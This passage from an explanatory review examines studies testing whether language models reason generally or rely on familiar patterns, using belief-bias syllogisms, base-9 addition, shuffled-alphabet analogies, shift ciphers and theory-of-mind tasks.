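They also tested arguments such as "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly." This is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might not include any roses. Replacing "all" and "some" with other wording made GPT-4 Turbo worse. Of 200 arguments, it got 33 right only in the usual wording and none right only in the new wording. Llama-3-70B showed no significant change with any prompt. This doesn't show that it was reasoning, because every argument in the set has the same invalid form, so a model that always answered "no" would also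 be unaffected.

Attributing the premises to respected sources such as Bloomberg and MIT had an even larger effect on GPT-4 Turbo, which got 47 arguments right without the sources but wrong with them, and only 2 the other way round. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to accept a claim from a reputable source. As a control, they also tested disreputable sources, such as an anonymous blog. GPT-4 Turbo got 13 arguments right only with the reputable sources and 13 right only with the disreputable ones. With that prompt, then, its errors seem to have come from adding a source at all, not from the source's reputation.

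McNemar's test can also miss large changes if they go in both directions. Adding reputable sources caused Claude 3 Opus to lose 19 correct answers and gain 28, which is not a significant difference. But its answer changed on 47 of 200 items, a flip rate of 23.5%. A model using general reasoning with few slips would not change its answers this often.

### Valid arguments with false conclusions

A story can also mislead by conflicting with what the reader knows. *If Pigs Could Fly... Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals* (Kumaraguru, 2026) gives this example: all pigs are animals, and all animals are birds, so all pigs are birds. The conclusion is false, but the argument is valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. People often judge such arguments invalid because they don't believe the conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

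Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, looked for the same bias in 11 language models. Most of the team, which includes Kumaraguru, works at IIIT Hyderabad in India, and one member is at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They built a test called CounterLogic from sets of things that contain one another, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. A computer combined true statements ("all Siamese cats are cats") and false ones ("all cats are Siamese cats") into arguments of nine logical forms, half of them valid. Crossing validity with the truth of the conclusion gives four kinds of argument:

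| Argument | Conclusion | Answer by logic | Answer by belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | true | valid | valid |
| valid | false | valid | invalid |
| invalid | true | invalid | valid |
| invalid | false | invalid | invalid |

The items in the two middle rows distinguish reasoning by logic from reasoning by belief. On CounterLogic and five other sets of problems, the models averaged 72% accuracy when the content agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, although they were instructed to ignore whether the statements were true. If the models had relied on belief alone, they would have rejected nearly every valid argument with a false conclusion, so they must have used the logic to some extent.

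The gap was small for arguments of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B", but more than 30 percentage points for "A or B; not A; therefore B", which suggests that negation makes the conflict worse. Adding more steps to an argument didn't widen the gap, which counts against the explanation that the models lose track of long chains of unfamiliar statements.

We can't tell from valid arguments alone whether a model's errors come from false conclusions or false premises, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. In the example about pigs, the false premise that all animals are birds might cause the error, regardless of the conclusion. Invalid arguments can separate the two causes because they can have true premises and a false conclusion.

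Joishy and colleagues reduced the gap by asking models first whether the conclusion is true in fact and then whether it follows from the premises. This method, which they call Flag & Reason, cut the gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4. If both figures refer to the same problems, split evenly between the two kinds, accuracy rose by about 7.5 points when the content conflicted with common knowledge and by only 0.5 when it agreed. The models could evidently follow more of the arguments than they had first judged correctly. Kumaraguru adds that putting both questions into a single prompt removed the gain.

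### Changing the rules

Stories about flying pigs contradict facts but don't change the rules of logic. In a counterfactual task, the experimenter changes one of the task's usual rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared how four models from 2023 performed on 11 familiar tasks and on altered versions of them.

Their simplest example is the sum 27 + 62. In ordinary base 10, the answer is 89. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. Adding the units gives 7 + 2, which is nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Adding the next column gives 2 + 6 + 1, which is nine again, so we write 0 and carry 1 once more. The answer is 100. Converting the numbers to base 10 confirms it:

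27 (base 9) = 2 × 9 + 7 = 25
62 (base 9) = 6 × 9 + 2 = 56
25 + 56 = 81 = 1 × 9² = 100 (base 9)

We add as in base 10, but carry at nine instead of ten. A model that still adds in base 10 would answer 89, a signature error that is especially clear because base 9 has no digit 9. A sum such as 21 + 34 would not reveal this error, since the answer is 55 in both bases.

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f that maps an input x to an answer under a set of conditions w, which they call a world. The same input may have a different answer if the default world is altered. If the altered version of the task is no harder, a model that has learned a general method that takes w into account should do about equally well in both worlds, while a model that has learned a procedure that works only under the default conditions should become less accurate.

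### Checking that the model understood the rule

A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret if the model may not have understood the instruction. Someone who has never heard of base 9 might give the base-10 answer and still be good at addition. To detect such misunderstandings, Wu and colleagues gave each model a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer differs between the two sets of rules. For addition, they asked for the next whole number after a given one. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9.

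When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 solved 98.2% of two-digit additions in base 10 but 38.6% in base 9. Misunderstanding the base is unlikely to explain most of this drop, because GPT-4 passed the check for base 9 on 90% of the questions. If it had a 90% chance of handling each of two carries correctly, and the carries were independent, it should have solved about 81% of the sums.

For the weaker models, the check makes the result less clear. Claude 1.3 solved 98.7% of the additions in base 10 and 0.9% in base 9, but it passed only 47.5% of the checks in base 9. It scored much lower on the base-9 sums than on the checks, so confusion about the base probably isn't the whole explanation. Since it passed every check in base 10, it may have failed checks in base 9 because it relied on a procedure for base 10.

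The table shows GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks with the step-by-step prompt. The last column shows its score on the comprehension check for the altered version.

| Task | Altered rule | Default (%) | Altered (%) | Check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a program prints | positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
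| Judging what follows from premises | premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Giving coordinates of objects | compass directions turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | rule for the number on the cards reversed | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
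| Naming a note in a well-known melody | different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |

In the chess task, half of the openings were legal, so 53.6% is little better than guessing, although GPT-4 always gave the pieces' starting positions correctly. The scores come from a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and can't be used to judge current models, but they are good evidence that accuracy on the usual version of a task can greatly overstate how general a model's method is.

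With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues emphasise that this is still below its 99.9% accuracy in base 10. But a model that had memorised only base 10 sums would not have improved so much, so GPT-4 must have been able to adapt at least part of its procedure.

### Are the altered tasks harder?

The drop in accuracy measures the effect of unfamiliarity only if the two versions are equally difficult. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always possible. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. To name a note of a melody in an unusual key, musicians often recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. (Wu and colleagues reply that needing the detour may itself be a sign of having learned the melody in only one key.)

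Comparing the altered versions with one another gives better evidence that familiarity matters than comparing them with base 10. If smaller bases were harder because their sums have more digits, base 8 would be harder than base 9, but GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9. With one worked example, the scores were 97.3% and 48.1%. Base 8 is common in computing and base 9 is rare, so GPT-4 had probably seen many more examples of base 8.

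When Wu and colleagues turned the directions in the compass task by 180°, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 9%, but that of PaLM-2, an older Google model, rose from 84% to 91%. The altered questions therefore can't be extremely difficult in themselves. PaLM-2 scored only 38% on a 90° turn, so it didn't have a fully general method either.

An altered rule may also allow a new shortcut. In the logic task, Wu and colleagues changed some premises by replacing a word, for example "dogs" with "headphones". A model could change the word back and solve the familiar problem without reasoning about the altered one. They suggest this may explain why performance dropped relatively little on that task. So an altered task can underestimate a model's reliance on familiar material as well as overestimate it.

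### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

A dispute about analogies centred on the question of added difficulty. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies, in which the solver sees how one string changes and applies the same change to another. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Other answers are defensible, so experimenters have to decide which ones to count as correct.

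In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 university students on most types of letter-string problem. They wrote many of the problems themselves and concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. But the new letter strings still followed the ordinary alphabet, which every model has seen many times.

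Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), objected that a general ability should not depend on the alphabet. They gave GPT-3 a made-up alphabet and required some steps of two letters instead of one, and it did worse. Because they made both changes at once, the decline could have come from the unfamiliar alphabet, the longer steps or the combination.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more gradually. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others from non-letter symbols. Each prompt listed the alphabet in full. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with 263 people.

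In one shuffled alphabet from this debate, which begins x y l k w b f z t n, the letter after f is z, and further along, the letter after v is g. So if q a h v changes to q a h g, then k w b f should change to k w b z. A model that still used the ordinary alphabet might answer k w b g instead.

On the simple problems, people did nearly as well with the new alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models did much worse. More complex problems, such as those that also reversed the string or inserted irrelevant letters, were less informative because both people and models did badly on them even with the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell also checked comprehension by asking for the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, and the models usually answered correctly.

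### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet also requires counting, which language models were known to be bad at. To see that one letter is two places after another, a model has to work out their positions in the list. It could fail at this and still be good at analogies.

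To remove the difficulty, they let a version of GPT-4 write and run short programs. They didn't tell it to count with the programs, but it typically did. In one printed solution, it used a program to find the positions of the letters, worked out in words that the last letter had moved two places, and then used another program to apply this rule. GPT-4's accuracy was not significantly different from people's when it could run code, but it was significantly lower when it couldn't. The results were similar with a new alphabet, so GPT-4 hadn't simply memorised the published problems.

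Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 with code 120 problems, and it performed at human level while getting 50 wrong. Its accuracy was 67% on problems with steps of one letter and 50% on those with steps of two. In 23 of the 50 errors, it applied a different but valid rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting them into order. People make errors of this kind about as often. But with only 120 problems, the standard error of GPT-4's accuracy is about 4.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of several points between GPT-4 and people.

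A more serious problem is that the two conditions differed in more than the use of code. GPT-4 was told to give only the answer in the condition without code, but it usually wrote out its reasoning at length in the condition with code. The written reasoning may therefore account for part of the improvement. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have shown how much the code contributed.

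One set of errors seems to support the explanation about counting. Ten problems extended a string by a letter two places further on. GPT-4 solved only the one in which it used code to measure the step. In the other nine, it wrongly took the step to be one letter. But these errors could also be failures of analogy. GPT-4 may have assumed the usual step without checking, and so failed to notice the relation it was supposed to copy, which is the central part of an analogy.

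Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks also limit how many of the models' errors can be explained by difficulty with counting. When the step is one letter, a model only has to find the next letter in the list, without counting positions, and the checks show that the models could usually do this. They might still have failed when they had to do it several times within a larger problem, but difficulty with counting explains errors on problems with steps of two better than errors on the simplest ones.

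Lewis and Mitchell found a similar weakness in a task that doesn't involve an alphabet. In a digit matrix, the solver works out the rule behind a grid of numbers and fills in the missing entry. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had always left out the bottom-right entry. When Lewis and Mitchell left out a random one instead, people did as well as before but the GPT models did much worse. Trouble counting positions in a shuffled list can't explain this, though having to use entries on both sides of the gap might make the task harder. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models, which is evidence that neither depends strongly on familiar numbers.

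Each side is right about a different claim. The original experiments showed that GPT-3 could solve many new analogies under familiar conditions. The shuffled alphabets showed that GPT models answering immediately relied on familiar conditions more than people did, so their method was not fully general. The experiment with code showed that GPT-4 could often find and apply the right relation in an unfamiliar alphabet if it could reason in writing and calculate positions reliably. That experiment didn't show that GPT-4 uses the same method when it answers without that help.

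### Separating unfamiliarity from added demands

Lewis and Mitchell's human participants serve as a control for difficulty. If the new alphabet made the problems much harder, people should have done much worse too. This control works only if the same steps are hard for people and models, but finding a position in a short list is easy for people and was hard for GPT-4. A problem can therefore become harder for the model while staying easy for people.

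A more direct control would test the extra step by itself, for example by asking which letter comes two places after f in the shuffled alphabet, using the same format as the analogy problem. If a model answers such questions reliably but still fails the analogies, counting isn't the main obstacle. If it fails both, the analogy score can't be used to measure its ability to reason by analogy. Using two-letter steps in the ordinary alphabet would also help, because it would test the longer step without the unfamiliar order.

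Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, could get different results. Such a model can write down every letter with its position, or check each carry in base 9, without running any code. Lewis and Mitchell used simple prompts without a chain of thought and left reasoning models for later work. The other letter-string experiments and those of Wu and colleagues also used earlier models. We can't assume the drops they found would be as large in the strongest models of 2026.

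There is some evidence of belief bias in newer models. Joishy and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. These two did worse when the content conflicted with common knowledge, so training a model to reason at length had not removed the problem by early 2025.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on a related problem in May 2026. The models had to say what 40 published studies had found about the effects of policies. Some of the findings were surprising. For example, parents came late more often after a daycare centre began fining them for it. Some questions offered three answers: an increase, a decrease or no significant change. When these questions were about surprising findings, GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 64.8% of the time.

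Asking the models to think step by step raised their accuracy by 26.7 points on the obvious findings and by 13.8 on the surprising ones. He concludes that written reasoning only partly overcomes an intuitive first answer. But averaged over all prompts, the models scored about the same on the three-answer questions about obvious findings (68.2%) and surprising ones (69%). A model could also have remembered the published results, so this is weaker evidence about reasoning than a test whose premises contain everything needed for the answer.

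## Predicting a whole accuracy curve for each strategy: shift ciphers

When a model did worse in base 9 or with a shuffled alphabet, the new version of the task might have been harder as well as less familiar. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses shift ciphers, a task in which one of the hardest versions is also the most familiar. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. For each strategy a model might use, we can predict how its accuracy should vary across the 25 possible shifts.

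To decode FDW with a shift of 3, we move each letter back three places:

F → C, D → A, W → T

The message is CAT. The alphabet wraps round, so moving A back one place gives Z. A cipher with a shift of k is usually called rot-k ("rot" is short for "rotation"), so this one is rot-3.

Larger shifts take more counting, up to a point, but they aren't always rarer. Rot-13 is by far the most common on the internet, because people on forums use it to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers. Rot-1 and rot-3 often appear in tutorials, rot-3 because Julius Caesar is said to have used it. Experimenters can also encode any string of letters, so the correct answer can be a common word or nonsense. They can therefore vary difficulty, familiarity and the plausibility of the answer separately, which is rarely possible with ordinary test questions.

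The idea came from an earlier study, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Autoregression here means predicting the next word of a text from the words before it, which is how language models do most of their learning. The study predicted that models would therefore do better on tasks that are common in text, and on problems whose correct answer is probable text, even when neither should matter. In one of the study's results, cited in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words.

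### Four strategies and their curves

Prabhakar and colleagues considered four strategies. The first, symbolic reasoning, applies the exact rule every time, so its accuracy should be 100% at every shift.

Noisy reasoning applies the same rule, but each step may go wrong. Suppose a model counts through the alphabet one place at a time, with a 1% chance of a mistake at each place. If each letter takes n steps, the chance of decoding a seven-letter word correctly is

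0.99^(7n),

ignoring mistakes that cancel out. The number of steps depends on the direction. Moving back k places leads to the same letter as moving forward 26 − k places, so a model that takes the shorter route needs

n = min(k, 26 − k).

For k = 3 this is min(3, 23) = 3, for k = 13 it is min(13, 13) = 13, and for k = 25 it is min(25, 1) = 1. The table shows the predicted accuracy in this example for a model that only counts backwards and for one that takes the shorter route.

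| Shift k | Steps, backwards only | Accuracy | Steps, shorter route | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 81% | 3 | 81% |
| 13 | 13 | 40% | 13 | 40% |
| 20 | 20 | 24% | 6 | 66% |
| 25 | 25 | 17% | 1 | 93% |

A model that only counts backwards should keep getting less accurate as the shift increases to 25. If accuracy instead rises between shifts of 20 and 25, the model is probably counting in whichever direction is shorter, because the forward route falls from six steps to one.

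Memorisation means recalling what was in the training text without being able to extend it to new cases. If a model relies on it, accuracy should spike at a shift of 13, have smaller peaks at other common shifts such as 1 and 3, and be low elsewhere. Probabilistic reasoning means choosing the most probable answer given the encoded text. If a model relies on that, its accuracy curve for common words should lie above its curve for nonsense.

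In the distance sweep for the car wash question, the experimenters compared two possible curve shapes. The cipher allows a more detailed comparison, since accuracy at a shift of 13 is enough on its own to separate noisy reasoning from memorisation.

### The experiment

Prabhakar and colleagues built seven-letter strings by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter one, so that every answer was two tokens long. They scored each string by the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, gave it after the words "The word is". They used these scores to form five groups, ranging from common words such as "mariner" and "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Each group had 100 strings for the main test. Encoding all 500 strings with each of the 25 shifts gives 12,500 problems.

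The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, and the prompt always stated the shift. Prabhakar and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt:

- The standard prompt gave one solved example without any steps.
- The letter-by-letter prompt showed a chain of thought that decoded each letter of the example on its own line.
- The arithmetic prompt showed how to turn each letter into a number, subtract the shift and turn the result back into a letter. It also listed the number of every letter.
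- The number prompt posed the same problem with sequences of numbers and no letters at all.

GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts with the standard prompt, averaged 32% with the letter-by-letter prompt, and was nearly perfect with the number prompt. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the core abilities needed for the cipher but didn't apply them reliably to letters.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the letter-by-letter prompt, because the number prompt also supplied a formula. To undo a shift of 13, for example, the model had to calculate

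(5 − 13) mod 26 = 18,

where "mod 26" means adding or subtracting 26 until the result is between 0 and 25. This is one subtraction instead of 13 steps through the alphabet. The arithmetic prompt supplied the formula too, and GPT-4 did better with it than with the letter-by-letter prompt. But its accuracy still had a spike at 13, which a model that simply followed the formula would not show.

With the letter-by-letter prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered at the largest shifts. Accuracy was highest at 13, 1, 3 and 2, the four most common shifts on the web. It also depended heavily on how probable the answer was. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable strings and 26% of the least probable. The curves for Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 had similar features.

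None of the four strategies can produce this pattern alone. Symbolic reasoning would have made no errors. Memorisation would not explain the recovery at large, uncommon shifts, and noisy reasoning would not explain the spike at 13 or the gap between common words and nonsense. Relying only on the plausibility of the answer would not explain why accuracy falls as the number of steps increases. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore describe GPT-4's behaviour as noisy reasoning influenced by memory and probability. As with mixtures of strategies in general, the averages don't show whether these influences act together on each word or GPT-4 uses different strategies for different words.

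### Testing the strategies by regression

To check that these features weren't just chance, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers. Like the mixed model for arithmetic problems, it relates the odds of a correct answer to several properties of the problem. Written as an equation, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ log P(answer) + b₂ log P(input) + b₃ freq(k) + b₄ k + b₅ min(k, 26 − k),

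where p is the probability that GPT-4 decodes the word correctly. Each coefficient measures the effect of one property when the others stay the same:

- b₁ should be positive if GPT-4 uses probabilistic reasoning, because P(answer) is the probability of the correct string.
- b₂ allows for the possibility that some encoded strings are easier to process than others.
- b₃ should be positive if GPT-4 relies on memory, because freq(k) is how often the shift occurs in C4, a large collection of web text.
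- b₄ should be negative if GPT-4 makes more errors as it counts further backwards.
- b₅ should be negative if it takes the shorter route and makes more errors when that route is longer.

The regression needs both b₄ and b₅ because the two kinds of noisy reasoning predict the same accuracy up to a shift of 13 and differ only at larger shifts.

The probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and the number of steps all had statistically significant effects. Prabhakar and colleagues don't report the coefficients, so readers have to judge the sizes of the effects from the accuracy scores. They also tested the fitted equation on 50 held-out strings from each group, and its predictions followed the overall trend in GPT-4's results.

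The evidence for memorisation rests on only 25 values of freq(k), despite the 12,500 problems, because every word encoded with the same shift has the same value. The value at shift 13 is much larger than the rest, and the other common shifts, 1, 2 and 3, are also easy. The estimate of b₃ therefore depends heavily on shift 13, and anything else unusual about rot-13 could be mistaken for the effect of its frequency. Each word also appears 25 times, once per shift, and an ordinary regression treats these as 25 independent observations.

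C4 is also an imperfect guide to GPT-4's training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 was less accurate with rot-13 than with rot-1 or rot-3, although C4 contains far more examples of rot-13. The paper suggests that forums, where rot-13 is most common, may make up a different share of GPT-4's training text than of C4. But GPT-4 could equally have done better with rot-1 and rot-3 because they take fewer steps.

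### When the final answer contradicts the chain

In the letter-by-letter prompt, GPT-4 wrote down each decoded letter and then the whole word. The letters should have spelled the word, but they often didn't. The table shows how many of 100 words fell into each category for the most and least probable groups.

| Shift and group | Chain right, answer right | Chain right, answer wrong | Chain wrong, answer right | Chain wrong, answer wrong |
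|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, common words | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Rot-4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rot-13, common words | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot-13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For rot-13, the chain was right for 16 common words and 16 nonsense strings, but the final answer was right for 70 common words and 26 nonsense strings. For rot-4, the chain was right for 26 common words and 21 nonsense strings, and the final answer for 53 and 8. So the probability of the word hardly affected whether GPT-4 got the separate letters right, and mattered mainly when it combined them into the final answer.

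A single wrong letter makes the whole chain wrong, so the share of correct chains is lower than the share of correct letters. If mistakes on different letters are independent, getting 16% to 26% of seven-letter chains right means getting 77% to 82% of the letters right. This agrees with Prabhakar and colleagues, who note in their conference poster that individual steps are usually correct.

With letters this unreliable, it can make sense to overrule them. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a word after seeing the chain:

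P(word | chain) ∝ P(chain | word) × P(word),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the chain spells "marined". If each letter is right 80% of the time and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other 25 letters, the final "d" is 100 times as probable if the true letter is "d" (0.8) as if it is "r" (0.2/25 = 0.008). "Mariner" is still the better guess if it was more than 100 times as probable as "marined" to begin with. A person reading a smudged message would make the same correction.

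The correction does harm when the message is nonsense, because a more plausible string is usually close to the right answer. At rot-4, GPT-4 gave the wrong final answer after 14 of its 21 correct chains for nonsense, compared with 7 of 26 for common words. Relying on plausibility is therefore a shortcut that fails when the message isn't ordinary language.

GPT-4 still needed to write out the decoded letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to write an asterisk in place of each one, its performance fell to about the level of the standard prompt, even if they also asked it to think of the letter without writing it down. GPT-4 did about as well with a faulty solved example as with a correct one, both when the example's letters were random and when the example used rot-14 but the prompt described rot-13. It seems to have taken the format from the example and the rule from the description.

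### Is the spike at 13 due to memory?

Accuracy could also spike at rot-13 without any memorisation, because counting 13 letters in either direction leads to the same letter. With rot-3, someone who counts in the wrong direction decodes FDW as IGZ instead of CAT. GPT-4 does seem to have made this mistake. For shifts of 20 to 23, Prabhakar and colleagues worked out which shift each letter in its chains corresponded to. The most common values included the correct shift k, but there was also a peak at 26 − k, as there would be if GPT-4 sometimes counted the shorter distance in the wrong direction.

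Harmless mistakes in direction may well account for part of the spike, since they would make the chain right more often. But they can't explain why GPT-4 gave the right answer after a wrong chain for 19 nonsense strings with rot-13, compared with one with rot-4. Plausibility can't explain these corrections either, because the strings are nonsense. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had also learned in training to go straight from rot-13 text to the answer. That fits the 19 cases better than the alternatives, though it remains an inference from behaviour.

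One could help measure the effect of direction by marking each letter correct if it matches a shift either way, then comparing rot-13 with rot-12 and rot-14. If the spike at rot-13 disappeared, the frequency of rot-13 would no longer be needed to explain it. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) scored whole answers in a similar way when they tested GPT-4o and several open-weight models with shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Accepting either direction didn't change any of the scores, so these models rarely, if ever, shifted an entire text the wrong way, though they might still have mixed directions within a text.

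Musawi and Lu's results also suggest that memory can be more specific than a single curve implies. GPT-4o decoded all of their English texts correctly with a shift of 3, 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9. For nonsense texts, the scores were 28%, 40% and 32%. Each score comes from only 25 texts, so the differences among the nonsense scores could easily be chance, but the advantage of a shift of 3 plainly did not carry over to nonsense. Musawi and Lu think GPT-4o may have memorised how particular English words look when shifted by 3. If so, it had not learned a general procedure for that shift, let alone one for every shift.

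### Why the task has to be simple

This method requires a number for each strategy at every shift. For noisy reasoning, experimenters need to know how many steps a problem takes; for memorisation, how often each version appears in training text; and for probabilistic reasoning, how probable each correct answer is. Experimenters can get all three, at least approximately, for a shift cipher. The cipher also works letter by letter, so errors in the chain of reasoning are easy to locate.

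Most tasks don't allow this kind of prediction. Nobody can count the steps needed to see that a car must be at the car wash, or find 25 versions of the Linda problem whose difficulty is known and unrelated to how often people discuss them. Shift ciphers are simple enough for such predictions, but they are only one, rather artificial task. Prabhakar and colleagues recognise this limit, and a model's mix of strategies may be quite different on tasks that people commonly give it.

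### Reasoning models

The percentages for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 are now mainly of historical interest, since all three models date from 2024 or earlier. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work from *Embers of Autoregression* with the reasoning model o1-preview. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On shift ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model also did better on probable answers when reversing lists of words and decoding Pig Latin, a children's word game.

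The effect of familiarity was harder to see. On the standard problems, o1-preview did about equally well on rot-13 and the much rarer rot-12. But when a model gets nearly everything right, its score can't show a difference in difficulty (a ceiling effect), so McCoy and colleagues made the problems harder by using less probable answers. On these, o1-preview did better with rot-13 than with rot-12. Counting steps predicts a slight difference the other way, because rot-12 needs one fewer step.

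The model also used far more tokens in its hidden chain of thought for rot-12 than for rot-13, although its accuracy was nearly the same. Token counts are a useful second measure when scores are close to 100%, much like the response times of the children who used Siegler's Rule II. Both comparisons have the weakness described above, because shifting by 13 gives the same result in either direction, so a model decoding rot-13 can't get the direction wrong. Sorting has no such symmetry, and o1-preview was still better at alphabetical order than at the less common reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i", which made the task harder.

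McCoy and colleagues suggest that the probability of the answer could affect a reasoning model in two ways. It may influence the text as the model writes it, as in other language models, or it may influence which of several lines of reasoning the model accepts. The second effect is visible in Musawi and Lu's test of QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with a readable chain of thought. On problems whose answers were nonsense, the model kept treating its results as possible errors because they weren't English, often ran out of space before answering, and got none right.

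This check would be sensible if the shift were unknown. *CipherBank* (2025), a test in which models must infer a cipher's rule, gives three solved examples with each problem, partly to prevent models from trying every known cipher until the output makes sense. But Musawi and Lu's prompts stated the shift, so it did not matter whether the result looked like English.

In February 2025, Musawi and Lu also gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 one nonsense text, "rakibo zlmqwe". It decoded the text correctly, after similar doubts. When asked to encode it with a shift of 3, it failed in all five attempts. The correct answer is "udnler coptzh", and the attempts, ignoring capital letters, were:

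- udnler copthz
- udnler copszh
- udnelr coptzh
- udnler copthz
- udnelr coptzh

Four of the five attempts contain the right letters with two neighbours swapped. Counting the wrong number of places would have produced wrong letters, as in the second attempt. R1 therefore seems to have shifted the letters correctly in most attempts and made its mistake when putting them in order, although one text is far too little to estimate how often this happens.

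*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests models on shift ciphers, using prompts that a model writes for the task as a whole. The prompts helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when the count passes the end of the alphabet. They also improved the scores of two reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on its low setting, but GPT-4o got worse at rot-10. The less common shifts had more room to improve because their scores started lower, so the larger gains there don't by themselves show that the prompts replaced memorisation with a general method.

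None of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026, and the prediction for memorisation may need revising before anyone tests those models. It is based on the assumption that models practise each cipher about as often as that cipher appears on the internet. But *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trains models on tasks that include a Caesar cipher, and a computer can generate any number of examples of it. If developers train their own reasoning models on such tasks, those models may have practised all 25 shifts equally, and we would no longer expect memorisation to produce a spike in accuracy at 13.

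*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model prefers some shifts without relying on web counts. The method is to give the model random letters as the encoded text and ask which shift was used. No shift is more plausible than another, so any consistent preference must come from the model. This would show which shifts a model favours, but not how well it can decode them.

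A flat curve at 100% would also be harder to interpret than Prabhakar and colleagues' four predictions imply. Symbolic reasoning predicts this curve, but a model could also produce it by memorising what each of the 26 letters becomes under each of the 25 shifts, which is only 650 pairs. Musawi and Lu point out that the cipher works equally well with an invented alphabet, as long as the prompt lists it. A model that applies the rule should still be able to decode a message in that alphabet, where the memorised pairs would not help.

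## Asking the question another way: tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs

Prabhakar and colleagues varied the cipher and kept the task the same. Experimenters can also keep a story nearly unchanged and ask about it differently, which can reverse a model's apparent failure or success. Both reversals have happened in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want.

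### The false-belief test

Psychologists often test theory of mind in young children by asking what someone with a false belief will do. In a well-known version, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, she should look in the basket, because she doesn't know the marble has moved. In another version, a crayon box turns out to contain sweets, and the child has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will think it contains.

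In early 2023, Michal Kosinski gave written versions of both tests to several language models and concluded that the best did about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman responded in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), making small changes to the stories in two tests that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had passed.

In the first story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. When GPT-3.5 was given the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" to complete, it correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a probability of 98% to John thinking that the cat is in the basket.

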